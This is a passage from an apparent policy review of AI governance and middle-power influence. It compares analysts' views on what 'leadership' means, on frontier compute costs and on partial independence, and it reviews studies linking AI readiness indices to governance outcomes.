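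Okolo and Raji want Global Majority countries to help originate agreements instead of being invited to sign finished ones. One of their examples is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations, but no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025.

Some analysts point to Rwanda as a better model. In April 2025 it hosted an AI summit with the World Economic Forum that drew more than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries. Forty-nine of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the resulting declaration, which came with a proposal for a $60 billion AI fund. Rwanda has no frontier developer, so the summit is further evidence that a country can convene governments without one. Raising money for the fund would be a harder test of Rwanda's influence.

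Host selections give the legitimacy argument some support. The UN reserves one co-chair of the Dialogue for a developing country, and Port of Spain came close to winning the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat. But regional fairness can bring in votes without being enough to win, as Port of Spain's loss and Namibia's failed bid for the Green Climate Fund show.

Most of WAICO's first members are developing countries, which appears to address the complaint about exclusion. But China drafted WAICO's treaty, so by Okolo and Raji's standard a long list of signatures is weak evidence of legitimacy. It would be stronger evidence if members from Africa or Latin America began to set WAICO's priorities.

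### Disagreements about facts and about "leading"

Some of these disputes disappear once the terms are defined. Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, distinguish "leading", which means being ahead, from "leadership", which means setting rules that others choose to follow. In their example, Usain Bolt was the fastest sprinter in the world, but his competitors did not treat him as their leader. Sebastian Coe, also an Olympic champion, went on to run the sport's governing body.

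By this definition, buying a country's technology does not make the buyer a follower. A government can use American models but still reject American ideas about regulation. The United States is ahead in AI, but it had few followers when it rejected global governance at the Security Council in 2025. It attracted more followers for its initiatives on supply chains and growth.

Hüsch claims that adoption cannot make a country a leader, while Leicht and Ball claim that middle powers can lead in adaptation. These claims are also compatible, because Hüsch means leadership in AI as a whole and Leicht and Ball mean being the best at one part of it. The Just Security article calls widespread use necessary for leadership, which does not contradict Hüsch because widespread use could be necessary but not enough.

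Hosting is not quite the same as leading. Switzerland is not ahead in AI, and it does not set the Dialogue's agenda merely by providing the venue. An author who says Switzerland cannot be an AI leader and one who calls it an excellent host may therefore both be right.

Analysts also disagree about facts, such as the cost of reaching the frontier. The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues puts a leading computing cluster at $20.6 billion in 2028. Leicht's estimate for chips and data centres is about 14 times as high. Much of the gap arises because the blueprint prices a single cluster, while Leicht prices everything a laboratory would need for four years. But Leicht also believes that experiments and AI coding agents use far more computing power than a model's final training. Better data from AI companies could show whether he is right.

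Analysts also disagree about the value of partial independence. Leicht thinks a laboratory behind the frontier would be useless in the emergency that justified building it. Brookings recommends that middle powers develop their own AI for power grids, hospitals and factories, where reliability and legal control may matter more than having the most capable model. Siyi Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) takes a similar position, recommending partnerships built on complementary strengths. Whether partial independence is useful depends on how much a lag of a few months matters for each use. It may make little difference to a hospital but could leave a cyber-defence agency exposed.

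A third factual dispute concerns regulation. Brookings calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management", whereas the Just Security article counts the EU among the leaders in regulating AI. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American companies behave, so the two differ mainly over how strong this influence is. It could well be enough to make a company document its models but not to make it supply them during a security dispute.

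### Has anyone estimated the weights?

None of these analysts uses data to estimate how much each factor contributes to winning a bid or leading a body. Hüsch uses argument and examples to rank economic power first. Chatham House's researchers studied national policies and strategies. The Atlantic Council's *The New Playbook for AI Leadership* (2026), which assesses the United Arab Emirates, combines global indices with local evidence under five pillars. This approach makes countries easier to compare, but it does not show which pillar brings influence abroad.

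*Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI* (Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, July 2026) comes closest to a statistical test. It compares the 2023 Oxford Insights readiness index with measures of governance, and reports a correlation of about 0.89, out of a maximum of 1, with the UN's index of digital government. A high correlation is unsurprising because the two indices partly measure the same things, such as infrastructure and skills.

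The study then tested whether improvements in readiness came before improvements in government. This part used about 495 annual observations from some 177 countries between 2019 and 2023, and compared each country with itself over time to remove the effect of lasting differences, such as a long tradition of good administration. The remaining effects were small and statistically uncertain. Adopting a first national AI strategy also had no clear effect.

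Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues conclude that readiness indicates "latent capacity", meaning resources that might bring influence later, and warn against using their results as eligibility thresholds. They have little data on diplomacy. AI-ready states in their study tend to have more diplomatic missions abroad, but the main outcome they measure is the quality of a government's digital services at home. They did not test whether readiness helps a country win votes, obtain a chair or attract a secretariat.
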